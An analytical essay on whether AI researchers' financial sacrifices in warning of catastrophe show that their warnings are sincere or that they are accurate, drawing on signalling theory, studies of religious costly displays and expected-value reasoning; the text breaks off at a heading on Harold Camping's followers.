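# Personal Sacrifice as Evidence of Sincerity Rather Than Accuracy in Beliefs About Risk

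## What a sacrifice is said to show about a warning

When someone gives up money to warn of a danger, other people often take the loss as a reason to believe the warning. People did this long before artificial intelligence, but they now argue about it most loudly over AI. Some researchers who build the most capable AI systems think these systems could one day escape human control and kill everyone. A few have given up well-paid jobs and shares in their employers to say so in public. Critics reply that such warnings bring the industry money, status or free marketing, while defenders point to what some of the people giving the warnings have sacrificed.

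### The marketing charge and the reply to it

The simplest charge is that a frightening product looks powerful, which attracts buyers and investors. Olson wrote in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (2026), "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch." Other critics see a political purpose. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports the suspicion that executives want to be seen as the best stewards of a dangerous technology, or want regulation that favours the firms already ahead. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies to twentieth-century businesses such as cigarette makers, which responded to bad findings by sowing doubt. He says the AI companies flood the debate with future risks. The linguist Emily Bender thinks the talk distracts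 from harm the companies are already doing, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

The sacrifice reply is about people rather than companies. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their…*, argues that anyone who dismisses the warnings as salesmanship must also account for the people who "have made personally costly moves in order to publicly sound the alarm". Its examples include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. When Kokotajlo resigned in 2024, he refused to sign a clause that would have barred him from disparaging the company. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the price of that refusal at approximately $2 million in company shares, which makes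 it hard to explain as a choice made for money.

Defenders have other arguments about motive. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the warnings are not a corporate publicity stunt, because the worry is decades old and predates the companies (testimony on openparliament.ca). The LessWrong post adds that Meta and Mistral, which also build AI models, do not talk about doom, though they presumably would if it sold software. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that the warnings invite hearings and pauses just when OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, which would make them very bad marketing. These are decent arguments against the idea that the companies invented the danger, but weaker ones against the idea that a company has found an old worry useful.

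Kokotajlo's loss is evidence about him, not about the executives who stayed and kept their shares. The LessWrong post itself describes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a cynical operator who will say whatever gets him ahead. A reader can accept everything the defenders say about the people who left and still distrust the people who run the companies.

### From the sacrifice to sincerity, and from sincerity to accuracy

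The defence contains two inferences, which people tend to make in one breath:

1. This person gave up a great deal to issue the warning, and someone who did not believe it would hardly have done that. So the person believes it.
2. The person believes it. So it is true, or at least more probable than it seemed before.

The first inference is about *sincerity*, whether the speaker believes what he or she says. The second is about *accuracy*, whether that belief matches the facts or, if it is a probability, the real chances. A man who tells his neighbours that the river will flood is sincere if he expects it to flood, and his belief is accurate if it does.

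Suppose a man who warns of a flood sells his house at a loss before the rains. His neighbours now have good reason to think he means it, but they have learned no more about the river than they would have from an equally sincere man who kept his house. If he reads the water gauges for a living, they should probably worry because of what he knows from the gauges, and the same would be true of a hydrologist who rents. To conclude that the warning is accurate, they need a further premise, roughly that people in his position who sincerely believe such things are usually right, and the sale of the house is not evidence for that.

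Press coverage of the AI resignations moves easily from the conclusion that a warning is sincere to the conclusion that it is accurate. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, shortly before his shares would have vested. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* goes from the lost shares to the idea that the risk is "real enough to walk away from a paycheck over". "Real" here describes both how the risk looks to the person who leaves and how large it is. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, separates the two. She credits Coxon with putting his money where his mouth is, and in the same column complains that his warning came with no proof. These remarks are consistent because the praise is for his sincerity and the complaint is about the evidence that he is right.

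Inferring sincerity from a sacrifice answers a charge of lying but not a charge of honest error, which is the charge the more careful critics make. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, calls the warnings part of the industry's sell, "intentional or not". A man can raise his former employer's valuation while believing every word he says, so Coxon's lost shares are irrelevant to this version of the charge. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He does not doubt Coxon's good faith but thinks he is wrong, because a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat has, and the extinction story depends on treating a manner of speaking about goals as a real cause. That may be a poor argument about AI, but any answer to it has to be about language models, and Coxon's forgone shares are not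 evidence about them.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* challenges the missing premise, that the people who make a technology must know best where it leads, and finds "dismayingly" little scrutiny of it. The premise is reasonable to the extent that people who train these systems see things outsiders don't. But familiarity with today's models is different from skill at forecasting how their successors will affect the world, and anyone who relies on the premise has to show that the first leads to the second.

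Some of the most alarmed people in the debate also separate the accuracy of a warning from what the person giving it gains or loses. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and the book's website addresses the marketing charge under the heading *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. It answers that a profitable danger may or may not be real, and adds, "If it's unprofitable, that also doesn't affect whether it's real." By this reasoning, citing someone's personal sacrifices in reply to the marketing charge does not show that their warning is accurate.

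A speaker's motives don't change the danger, but they do affect how much a listener can learn from a warning. Someone who had dismissed a warning as a lie, and then finds that the speaker meant it, gains the honest opinion of an informed person. The value of that opinion depends on how often such opinions turn out to be right, which the size of the speaker's sacrifice does not measure.

Besides lying or making an honest error, a person can be biased. Someone who owns shares may sincerely come to believe whatever suits the share price. In the discussion under *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, another LessWrong post, an Anthropic employee describes considering giving away all their equity, mainly so that the company would have one employee who was visibly free of that bias. The employee did not expect the gift to change much else. That seems a fair estimate, since giving up shares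 removes one suspected source of error and leaves the others.

### What counts as giving something up

Much of the money in these stories is *equity*, which is pay in company shares. Employees don't own the shares until they *vest*. At Anthropic that takes six months, and Coxon left after four, so he owned none of his, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026).

The size of a sacrifice is its *opportunity cost*, which is the value of the best option realistically open to the person minus the value of the one they chose. A hypothetical researcher who leaves a job paying $700,000 a year for one paying $200,000 has an opportunity cost of $500,000 a year. If the fame from her resignation leads to a book contract that pays another $100,000 a year, the cost falls to $400,000 a year.

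The charge of self-interest covers more than wages. Big Technology defends the researchers against the charge that their warnings are marketing, but says that speaking out is good marketing for the whistleblowers themselves, who can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. It adds, correctly, that this does not invalidate the warnings. But it does mean that the value of the abandoned shares can overstate what a person lost. A full accounting would also include attention and standing among friends, which nobody has a good way to value in money.

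### Why a catastrophe estimate is hard to score

The beliefs at issue are mostly a matter of degree. A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow has a credence of 30% in rain. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about one in ten of the days when she gives a 10% chance of rain.

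A *catastrophe estimate*, which people in the industry call "p(doom)", is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster by some date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the odds people cite as 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Elon Musk has put the odds as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as Ghaffary reports. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to the goals their makers intend, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, said 70%. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, both men's estimates were for a world without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

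Knowing that Hubinger and Williams are both sincere does little to help a listener decide whether to plan for a one-in-ten chance or a seven-in-ten chance. Their estimates do not strictly contradict each other, since "more than 10%" is only a minimum.

A listener can ignore a weather forecaster's character and check her record. After a few hundred forecasts, the record is long enough to show whether it rains on about 10% of the days when she gives a 10% chance of rain. Human extinction can happen at most once, so forecasts of it can never build up such a record. Suppose ten years pass without a catastrophe. Someone who had put the chance of one in that decade at 10% gave this outcome a probability of 90%, while a sceptic who had said 1% (an invented figure, for comparison) gave it 99%. The outcome is only 1.1 times as probable on the sceptic's view, which is hardly a reason to prefer that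 view. Someone who had said 70% does worse, having given the outcome a probability of only 30%. Even that wouldn't show the estimate was wrong, because good weather forecasters who give a 70% chance of rain see no rain three times in ten.

If the catastrophe is extinction and it happens, nobody will be left to check the estimates. An estimate that assumes no new regulation can't be tested if governments regulate. There is also no agreed test for whether things have gone really, really badly, so Amodei's 25% and Musk's 20% may refer to different events.

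Big Technology concludes that the risk is completely unquantifiable and that the percentages are guesswork that looks mathematical. The first claim is too strong, because a person can have a reasonable credence about a one-time event and give reasons for it that others can check. But outsiders lack a track record that would help them tell a reasonable number from a bad one, which is probably why sacrifice carries so much weight in the AI debate. Listeners who cannot check the forecasts judge the forecaster instead, and giving up a fortune is about the most visible evidence they have.

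### When the sacrifice changes the belief

A third possibility is that the sacrifice changes the belief. The discussion so far has assumed that the belief came first, stayed fixed, and caused the sacrifice. But a researcher might resign with a credence of 10% in catastrophe (the numbers here are invented). A year later she has lost her shares and most of her old colleagues, and she dislikes the thought that she may have lost them for nothing. Her credence drifts up to 30%, though she has learned nothing new about AI. The theory of cognitive dissonance, on which people ease the discomfort of conflicting thoughts by changing one of them, would predict such a shift. She would pass any test of sincerity, but the extra 20 points would reflect her losses rather than new evidence.

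The argument therefore begins with how a loss can show sincerity and how strong a belief it implies. It then covers how a loss can strengthen the belief behind it, with failed prophecies as the hardest case. The last topic is accuracy, first among people who stake their own money or safety on a claim, then among the AI researchers who gave up income.

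## How giving something up can show that a belief is sincere

A researcher can say that AI may kill everyone just as easily without believing it, so a listener needs evidence besides the words to tell whether the researcher is sincere. Economists have a standard account of what such evidence has to be like, which they first worked out for the case of people applying for jobs.

### What makes a signal informative

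Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers an employer who can't tell before hiring which applicants will be productive. All of them want to seem productive, so what they say about themselves doesn't help much, but the employer can see how much education they have. The rest of Spence's argument depends on his assumption that education costs productive people less than unproductive people. He counts time and "psychic" costs as well as money, so a degree costs less for someone who finds studying easy, even if everyone pays the same fees.

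In his numerical example, an unproductive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a productive worker is worth 2. Each unit of education costs an unproductive worker 1 and a productive worker ½. The employer believes anyone with at least *t* units is productive, and so pays those people 2 and everyone else 1.

- An unproductive worker who gets *t* units ends up with 2 − *t*. If *t* is more than 1, he would have done better to skip the education and take the wage of 1.
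- A productive worker who gets *t* units ends up with 2 − *t*/2. If *t* is less than 2, this is better than taking the wage of 1.

So if the employer sets *t* anywhere between 1 and 2, only the productive workers get the education, and he is right about everyone he hires. They learn nothing useful from it in this example, and it is informative only because the others would lose money by getting it. Once *t* is high enough to deter unproductive workers, raising it further will, in Spence's words, "improve the quality of the sorting not one bit".

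The arrangement can also fail. Suppose half the workers are productive, and the employer pays 1.5 (the average worth of a worker) to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. Now even unproductive workers gain by getting the education, since 1.5 − 0.4 is more than 1. Everyone gets it, and the employer learns nothing from it. But any worker who went without it would be worse off, so the requirement can last indefinitely.

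The biologist Amotz Zahavi made a similar argument about animals in 1975. A long tail hinders a bird, but a strong bird can bear the hindrance better than a weak one, so a female who prefers long tails ends up with strong mates. Economists and biologists call such an act or trait a *costly signal*. It informs observers because those who lack the quality in question would lose more than they gained by displaying it. The name is a little misleading, because honest signalers don't need to lose much. A gang tattoo is almost no burden to a loyal member, but it could get him killed if he tried to join a rival gang. A man who is planning to defect will therefore avoid the tattoo, so having one is decent evidence of loyalty.

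### A resignation as a signal

Suppose an AI company employs two kinds of researcher (the numbers in this example are invented). The sincere ones believe that AI may well cause a catastrophe. The insincere ones don't, but they want the public to think they do, because people listen to worried researchers and pay them to speak. Being believed by the public is worth $400,000 to a researcher of either kind. To be believed, she has to resign and give a warning, which means giving up $600,000 in pay.

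An insincere researcher would be giving up $600,000 for something worth $400,000, so she stays. A sincere researcher also gains peace of mind from leaving, because she no longer spends her days building something she thinks could kill her children. That is worth $300,000 to her, so her net cost falls to $300,000 and resigning leaves her $100,000 better off. If she expects a catastrophe soon, she also has less use for pay that would arrive after it. Only sincere researchers resign, so a listener who understands the situation can be certain that a researcher who resigns is sincere.

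The signal works because being believed is worth $400,000, which is more than the net cost to a sincere person and less than the net cost to an insincere one. Both forgo the same pay, but the sincere person's net cost is lower because they get more in return.

People who choose to give something up usually get something they value more, even if it is only a clear conscience, so a sincere researcher can make a sacrifice and still come out ahead. She may be sincere even if she profits from her resignation through podcasts and book deals, as some people complain that whistleblowers do. The profit is a reason to doubt her sincerity only if it would also have tempted someone who didn't believe in the risk to resign.

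If newspapers take an interest, researchers who resign become famous, and being believed is worth $700,000 instead of $400,000. Sincere researchers then gain $400,000 by resigning and insicere ones gain $100,000, so both kinds resign and the listener can no longer tell them apart. They still forgo the same $600,000 as before, but that sacrifice is no longer evidence of sincerity.

The signal fails in a different way if being believed is worth too little. If it is worth only $200,000, even sincere researchers would lose by resigning, so nobody does. An outsider might conclude that nobody at the company is worried, though the sincere researchers are as worried as before. Spence makes a related point about signals that come only in fixed amounts. If workers in his example could get only one unit of education or three, no threshold would work, because one unit wouldn't deter the unproductive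 and three would deter even the productive. Researchers' choices are similarly limited. They can't partly resign, and their contracts and vesting dates largely fix what resigning costs.

The example also implies that everyone who stays is insincere, which shouldn't be assumed of real people. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% while working at Anthropic. Someone who thinks his work makes AI safer may need to stay for his own peace of mind. Staying can therefore be only weak evidence of insincerity, even if resigning would be good evidence of sincerity.

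In the example, the size of the loss doesn't matter once it is large enough to deter the insincere. But a real listener doesn't know what fame is worth to the speaker. For him, a loss of $2 million is better evidence of sincerity than a loss of $600,000, because fewer people could expect a warning to earn them $2 million.

Spence's employer has another advantage over someone listening to an AI researcher, because he can watch the people he hires at work and find out whether the educated ones are productive. If education stopped being informative, he would notice and change what he pays. Nobody can observe a researcher's beliefs this way, so if resigning became fashionable or lucrative enough to attract the insincere, listeners could go on treating it as proof of sincerity for years with nothing to correct them.

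### Other reasons to resign

A person can gain more than peace of mind from leaving a job. Spence makes a similar point about education in a footnote, noting that people may also enjoy it or gain status from it, and that these benefits should be counted along with wages. The table counts such additional benefits for the insincere researcher, with the value of being believed back at $400,000 and the forgone pay at $600,000. All the figures are invented.

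| Another reason to leave | Worth to her | What she gains by resigning and warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | −$200,000 |
| She has burnt out and wants to stop | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| She has quarrelled with her employer and would enjoy embarrassing it | $220,000 | $20,000 |
| She has the chance of a better career elsewhere | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Her friends would think more of her for leaving | $350,000 | $150,000 |

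Any of these is enough to make her resign and warn of a danger she doesn't believe in. If burnout alone would have made her leave, her lost pay is no evidence that the warning is sincere, because she would have lost it whether or not she gave the warning.

A loss is better evidence of sincerity when the person suffered it for the sake of the warning. Daniel Kokotajlo's shares are unusually good evidence because he put them at risk by refusing to sign away the right to criticise OpenAI. A researcher who was merely tired, or who had a better offer, could have signed and left with the shares. The evidence isn't perfect, since a quarrel with the company would also explain the refusal, but burnout and career plans would not.

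Loyalty to a group is harder to rule out as a motive. A researcher whose friends all worry about AI may resign partly because they would admire it, or because staying had become awkward around them. She may also share their belief. People can fall somewhere between holding a belief and faking it, as when they absorb an opinion from friends without much thought.

These other motives usually weaken the evidence without destroying it. Suppose that 20 of 100 sincere researchers and 5 of 100 insincere ones resign and give a warning. Then 20 of the 25 who resign, or 80%, are sincere. Now suppose that 15 more people from each group leave because of burnout or a better offer, and also give a warning. Then 35 of the 55 who resign, or about 64%, are sincere. A listener who started at 50% has reason to raise his estimate by about 14 percentage points, instead of the 30 he would have added if he had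 ignored the other motives.

### Why the signal is about the person and not about AI

In these models, a signal reveals a trait of the sender. The trait is productivity in Spence's model, strength in Zahavi's, and, in the resignation example, whether the researcher believes her own warning. Spence's condition shows why her resignation does not also signal that the warning is accurate.

A resignation can distinguish accurate researchers from mistaken ones only if resigning is a smaller sacrifice for the accurate ones. Imagine two colleagues who both put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, one after careful work and the other after misreading the same papers. They earn the same salary and would be equally relieved to leave. The size of the sacrifice depends on what they believe, and they believe the same thing, so if one is willing to resign, the other is too. Someone who sees both resign learns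 that both are sincere but can't tell which one read the papers correctly.

Spence notes that education can be a useful signal for one kind of job and useless for another, because it may be easy to get for people with one ability but not for people with a different one. Likewise, a resignation can be an excellent signal that someone is sincere without indicating whether their belief is accurate.

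If people with better evidence were generally more confident, they would find it easier to resign, and a resignation would be weak evidence that their belief is accurate. But people are also confident because of temperament or because everyone they know agrees with them, so a listener would need an independent reason to think that confident people in this field have better evidence.

### Strict churches and demanding communes

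Researchers have looked for costly signals in religion more than almost anywhere else, since religions ask people to give up food, sex, money and time. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994) that these demands help a church by keeping out free riders, who would enjoy the company and mutual help while contributing little. A rule about dress or diet may be equally tiresome for everybody, but someone who plans to stay for life gets decades of fellowship in return, while someone who plans to leave in a year does not. As with the two kinds of researcher, a sacrifice can separate the two groups even when it is equally hard for both, as long as they benefit differently.

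Sosis and Bressler tested a version of this idea in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003). They counted the burdensome requirements that each of 83 religious and secular nineteenth-century communes imposed on its members, such as restrictions on food, sex, marriage and possessions. Henrich reports in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* that the number of requirements strongly predicted how long the religious communes lasted, but not how long the secular ones did.

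The usual interpretation is that the rules drove away uncommitted people, and that those who remained cooperated better. A commune's survival is only indirect evidence of this. Experiments that Sosis ran with Bradley Ruffle on Israeli kibbutzim, or collective settlements, measured cooperation more directly. As Henrich describes them, two anonymous players could each put money into a common pot, which the experimenters increased by 50% and split equally. A player who put in $10 would add $15 to the pot and get $7.50 of it back, so a purely selfish player would put in nothing. On the religious kibbutzim, members who attended public rituals more often contributed more. Frequent attenders were also much more generous to members of their own kibbutz than to other Israelis, while members of secular kibbutzim treated the two alike.

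These results concern commitment to a group and willingness to cooperate with it, not whether the group's beliefs are true. For example, the Shakers required celibacy, while the Oneida Community practised a form of group marriage. Both lasted for decades, but their beliefs about what God wanted conflicted, so at least one community was wrong.

Even as evidence about commitment, the commune study is ambiguous. The rules may have selected people who were already committed, or they may have made ordinary members more committed after they joined. Some members and leaders thought the rules increased commitment, which a signalling model doesn't predict. Henrich also finds it far from clear how signalling would predict which communes survive over decades. And he asks why, if more requirements meant more cooperation, people who had evolved to send costly signals wouldn't keep inventing more requirements.

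It is also unclear whether AI researchers are more like the religious communes or the secular ones. Henrich suggests that sacrifices matter more for religious beliefs partly because events rarely refute those beliefs, whereas secular ideologies are tested against events. The belief that AI will cause a catastrophe within a certain number of years is secular, but for now it is about as hard to refute as a belief in the afterlife.

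### Why people copy beliefs that others have paid for

In a signalling model, the listener finds out what someone believes. Henrich has a theory of why the listener should come to believe it too, which the model leaves unexplained. He begins by observing that people learn most of what they know from others. Before language, this was fairly safe, because learners had to watch what people did, and anyone who wanted to mislead them about which foods were good would have had to eat the bad ones. With language, a liar can say that blue mushrooms are delicious without ever eating them.

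Henrich proposes that natural selection gave people a partial defence against being deceived. They pay attention to acts that a person would be unlikely to perform if he believed something different from what he says. For example, a man who says that blue mushrooms are safe might eat some. Henrich first called these acts "inferentially potent displays" and later *credibility-enhancing displays*, now the usual name. Someone who didn't hold the belief would expect to lose too much by the act, and seeing it leads observers to adopt the belief. A believer may give up nothing, since the man who eats the mushrooms comes to no harm if they are in fact safe.

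The experiments he cites in support are mostly with children. In one, a woman offered an unfamiliar food to children aged between 14 and 48 months. When she only put it down and said it was something to eat, 25% tried it, but when she also ate some, 75% did. In another group of studies, a child watched someone play a miniature bowling game, with a charity jar beside it, and win tokens that could buy prizes. Players who merely said that one ought to give had little or no effect on what the child later gave. When the player gave away some tokens, the child gave more, and the effect was still there when researchers tested the children months later.

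The children may have copied the adults without thinking about what the adults believed, and Henrich calls the evidence suggestive. A later paper by Kraft-Todd and colleagues, *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018), gives more direct evidence. It found that people's willingness to imitate a practice depended partly on what they thought the practitioner believed, as Henrich's theory implies.

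Henrich also built a mathematical model of how such beliefs spread. Each person either holds a certain belief or doesn't, and either performs a costly practice or doesn't. The belief might be that God is watching, and the practice might be sitting through long rituals. At each step a learner meets one other person and may copy the belief, the practice or both. Learners prefer to copy successful people, and the practice makes people less successful by an amount *c*. Two things work in the other direction:

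- Believers find the practice attractive, by an amount *b*. If you think God is watching, the ritual seems worth your time.
- Learners give extra weight, ψ, to a believer who also performs the practice. They give a smaller amount of extra weight, δ, to a disbeliever who abstains from it.

In this model, the practice spreads when the share of believers exceeds *c*/*b*, and the belief spreads when the share of people who perform the practice exceeds 1 / (1 + (ψ/δ)(1 − *c*)). With invented values of 0.2 for *c*, 0.5 for *b*, 0.3 for ψ and 0.1 for δ, the practice spreads once more than 40% of people hold the belief, and the belief spreads once more than about 29% perform the practice. Everyone ends up believing and practising if a society starts above both thresholds, while both the belief and the practice die out if it starts below both. A society above only one threshold can reach either outcome,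 depending on exactly where it starts and whether the belief or the practice changes faster. If learners give no extra weight to people who act on what they say, so that ψ and δ are both zero, the practice always disappears.

Neither threshold depends on whether the belief is true. Henrich assumed for simplicity that the belief has no direct effect on how well a person does in life, so a false belief with the same values of *c*, *b*, ψ and δ would spread just as a true one would. This shows that a whole population can come to hold a false belief and make regular sacrifices for it, with every member impressed by the others' evident sincerity. It doesn't show that false beliefs spread as easily as true ones in reality, where a person who is wrong about mushrooms gets sick and others no longer want to copy them.

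People can adopt true and false beliefs together, as happened in the New Guinea village of Irakia. In 1971 its senior men wanted to raise more pigs and decided to copy the Fore, a neighbouring people known for their success with pigs. They told the villagers to plant more sweet potatoes for the pigs and to stop killing pigs that broke into gardens. They also told everyone to sing, dance and play the flute for the pigs, to make them grow faster and bigger. Pig production rose at first, presumably because of the sweet potatoes. The villagers had seen the Fore go to the trouble of playing music to their pigs, which was good evidence that the Fore believed it worked. But because the Fore were also successful, it's impossible to say how much the villagers were influenced by that success and how much by the effort the Fore put into the music.

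Henrich notes that beliefs tend not to last when experience can refute them directly. For example, various groups have believed that a ritual would protect them from bullets, usually not for long. Experience has not yet tested catastrophe estimates in this way, so if people do tend to copy beliefs that others have made sacrifices for, little stops them from copying a mistaken one.

### Trusting someone and agreeing with her

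Signalling and credibility-enhancing displays are easy to confuse because both involve sacrifices that observers find convincing. A signalling model takes people's beliefs as given and explains how observers can tell who believes what, whereas Henrich takes it as given that sacrifices impress observers and explains how a belief spreads as a result. Someone who reads a researcher's resignation as a signal might stop calling her a shill, or might hire her for a job where sincerity matters. Someone who responds to it as a credibility-enhancing display raises his own estimate of the chance of catastrophe. An observer could respond in either way, or both.

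Henrich thought his account better explained religious rituals, because he couldn't see why a ritual would burden an unbeliever more than a believer. But a signal works just as well if the burden is the same and the benefit differs, as it does for Iannaccone's churchgoers. Henrich also objected that nobody had shown mathematically how costly signals could sustain cooperation in large groups. Later modelling has made some progress on that, although it uses somewhat different games from the ones he had in mind.

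His own theory has a gap in the part most relevant to warnings about AI. The habit of trusting people who act on their beliefs makes good sense for judging which mushrooms are safe to eat, because a learner who copies the wrong person soon finds out. It is less obvious that people would have evolved to apply the habit to claims that nobody can check. But nothing would have stopped them from applying it to those claims either, so they may well do so by default.

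Part of the signalling explanation is also untested. To confirm that an act is a costly signal, a researcher has to show that the people who don't perform it would not benefit from doing so. Biologists have done this with birds by attaching long tail feathers to short-tailed males and watching how well they flew and mated. It is much harder with people, because researchers can't randomly assign half of the insincere employees at an AI company to resign and then check whether they regret it.

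The evidence on how observers react is better. Hall and colleagues found in *Costly Signaling Increases Trust, Even Across Religious Affiliations* (2015) that people put more trust in someone who made costly religious donations, even when the donor belonged to a different religion. A Christian can trust a Muslim more for giving generously to his mosque without becoming more inclined towards Islam.

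Opinions on public questions seem easier to change. Henrich describes a 1966 experiment in which Walster and colleagues had people read newspaper articles about changes to the criminal justice system. The speaker in each article was either a famous prosecutor or a criminal, and he argued either for or against his own interests. Readers moved further towards the speaker's opinion when he argued against his interests, which makes sense, since they had more reason to think he meant it. But a criminal arguing against his interests also persuaded them more than a prosecutor arguing for his own. The prosecutor presumably knew more about the courts, but these readers gave more weight to their suspicion about his motives than to his expertise.

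## What probability of catastrophe a forgone income implies

Even if a researcher's sacrifice shows that she means her warning, its size doesn't tell us how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who gave up a million dollars need not be nearly certain, because people go to a lot of trouble over small probabilities, as parents do when they strap their children into car seats for trips they fully expect to survive.

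### One sacrifice, many credences

Imagine a researcher deciding whether to leave an AI company and campaign for stricter rules. If she weighs the choice by its expected results, she leaves when

*p* × *r* × *V* + *m* > *C*

- *C* is the income she gives up.
- *p* is her credence in catastrophe.
- *r* is the fraction of that risk she expects to remove by leaving.
- *V* is the value, in dollars, that she places on preventing the catastrophe.
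- *m* is the personal rewards of leaving, such as peace of mind or the admiration of friends.

She expects to lower the probability of catastrophe by *p* × *r*, and that reduction is worth *p* × *r* × *V* to her.

In an invented example, *C* is $1 million, *V* is $1 trillion and *m* is zero. The researcher has a credence of 50% and expects leaving to remove 2 millionths of the risk. Leaving is then worth 0.5 × 0.000002 × $1 trillion, or $1 million, which just justifies the sacrifice. Her colleague has a credence of only 5% but expects leaving to remove 20 millionths of the risk, perhaps because he knows some senators. For him, leaving is worth 0.05 × 0.00002 × $1 trillion, which is also $1 million. If both resign, an observer can't tell from the resignations that her credence is ten times his.

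The resignation shows only that *p* × *r* is at least about one in a million, and many pairs of numbers satisfy that.

| Credence in catastrophe | Fraction of the risk the person must expect to remove |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 in a million |
| 50% | 2 in a million |
| 5% | 20 in a million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 in a million |

A person who thinks disaster is unlikely but hopes to do a lot to prevent it can therefore make the same sacrifice as a person who is nearly certain of disaster. The lowest credence that could justify the sacrifice is one in a million, and only for someone who expected to remove the entire risk alone.

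A larger loss doesn't solve the problem. If the researcher had given up $3 million, and we still assumed she expected to remove two-millionths of the risk, the formula would give a credence of 150%. Since a credence can't exceed 100%, she must have expected to remove more of the risk, valued preventing the catastrophe more than we assumed, or gained something else by leaving.

The value of $1 trillion is a guess, and arguably too low, since it comes to about $125 for each person alive. Someone who valued each life at $1 million would have a *V* of $8,000 trillion. With a credence of 5%, she would need to remove only 2.5 billionths of the risk to justify giving up $1 million. People don't decide to resign by doing this calculation, but it shows how little worry a sacrifice requires from someone who cares a great deal about the outcome.

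Personal rewards also lower the required credence. If leaving brings the researcher relief and admiration that she values at $600,000, she needs a credence of only 20% instead of 50%. She might even leave without expecting to change anything, because she thinks it wrong to help build a machine that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. In that case *r* is zero, and she values a clear conscience more than the money.

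The person in an office who is most worried about catastrophe may be the one who stays. Someone with a 90% credence in catastrophe who expects leaving to remove only half a millionth of the risk would be giving up $1 million for $450,000 worth of safety, so he keeps his job. Because *r* measures the effect of leaving compared with staying, it is negative for a safety researcher who thinks she does more good inside the company, and a higher credence gives her a stronger reason to stay.

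Daniel Kokotajlo, who later put his OpenAI shares at risk, has described a similar gap between what a person does and what he believes. In *How can I bet on short timelines* he gave a chance of about 50% that the "point of no return", after which it would be too late to change the outcome, would come by 2030. He added that people should act as if early dates were more likely than they are, because they have more influence over what happens in those cases. Suppose someone thinks the danger has a 20% chance of coming early and an 80% chance of coming late, but could do ten times as much about an early danger. He should put most of his effort into the early case, and anyone who inferred his beliefs from his work would wrongly conclude that he thinks the danger will probably come early.

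One could instead ask the researcher how likely she thinks catastrophe is. Her sacrifice gives some reason to trust her answer, but it doesn't confirm the number she gives. She could have given up the same income if she thought the risk was 10% but said 50% to get news coverage.

### What later money is worth to someone who expects a catastrophe

The cost of leaving also depends on what the researcher believes. Suppose she would receive $1 million in a few years if she stayed, but believes there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe before then. The money would be useless to her after a catastrophe, so the promised payment is worth at most $500,000 to her now. It is worth less if she is impatient or thinks the company may fail.

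If *q* is someone's credence that catastrophe will come before a payment of *C*, the payment is worth at most (1 − *q*) × *C* to her. At a credence of 5%, $1 million is worth at most $950,000, and at 99% it is worth at most $10,000. The date of the payment matters because she may think catastrophe likely in her lifetime but very unlikely before her next payday. Next month's salary would then keep nearly all its value, while shares she can't sell for five years might lose much of theirs.

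The headline sum therefore overstates the loss she feels, and the overstatement grows with her pessimism. An admirer can't consistently say both that she was almost sure the world would end before she could collect $1 million and that losing it felt like losing $1 million. The loss is still good evidence that she is sincere, because someone faking the belief would feel the loss of the full million.

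*How much money should we be saving for retirement* applies the same discount to pensions. It proposes a rule of thumb for people who expect transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world drastically: multiply the amount they would otherwise save by the probability that it will *not* arrive before they retire. Someone who gives it a 30% chance of arriving before then would save 70% of the usual amount.

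A researcher may have an empty pension account because she expects to be dead by retirement, but *You can't really bet on doom* points out that some people care much more about the present than the future, or are just bad at saving. Her savings are therefore not necessarily a better guide to her credence than her resignation.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish extend the reasoning to whole markets. If people generally expected AI to kill them soon, they would save less. They would also save less if they expected AI to make them rich, because an extra dollar would matter less to them later. Either way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings, so real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high. But real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is a long way off or the markets are badly wrong.

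This doesn't show that investors think such AI is unlikely to arrive soon. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* replies that an investor who expects it soon can profit from rising interest rates only if they rise early enough for her to enjoy the money. That would require very many other people to start saving less first. Her bet would then depend on when ordinary consumers change their habits, and she might sensibly decline it even if she were sure the AI would arrive soon.

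### Harold Camping's followers and the money after May 21

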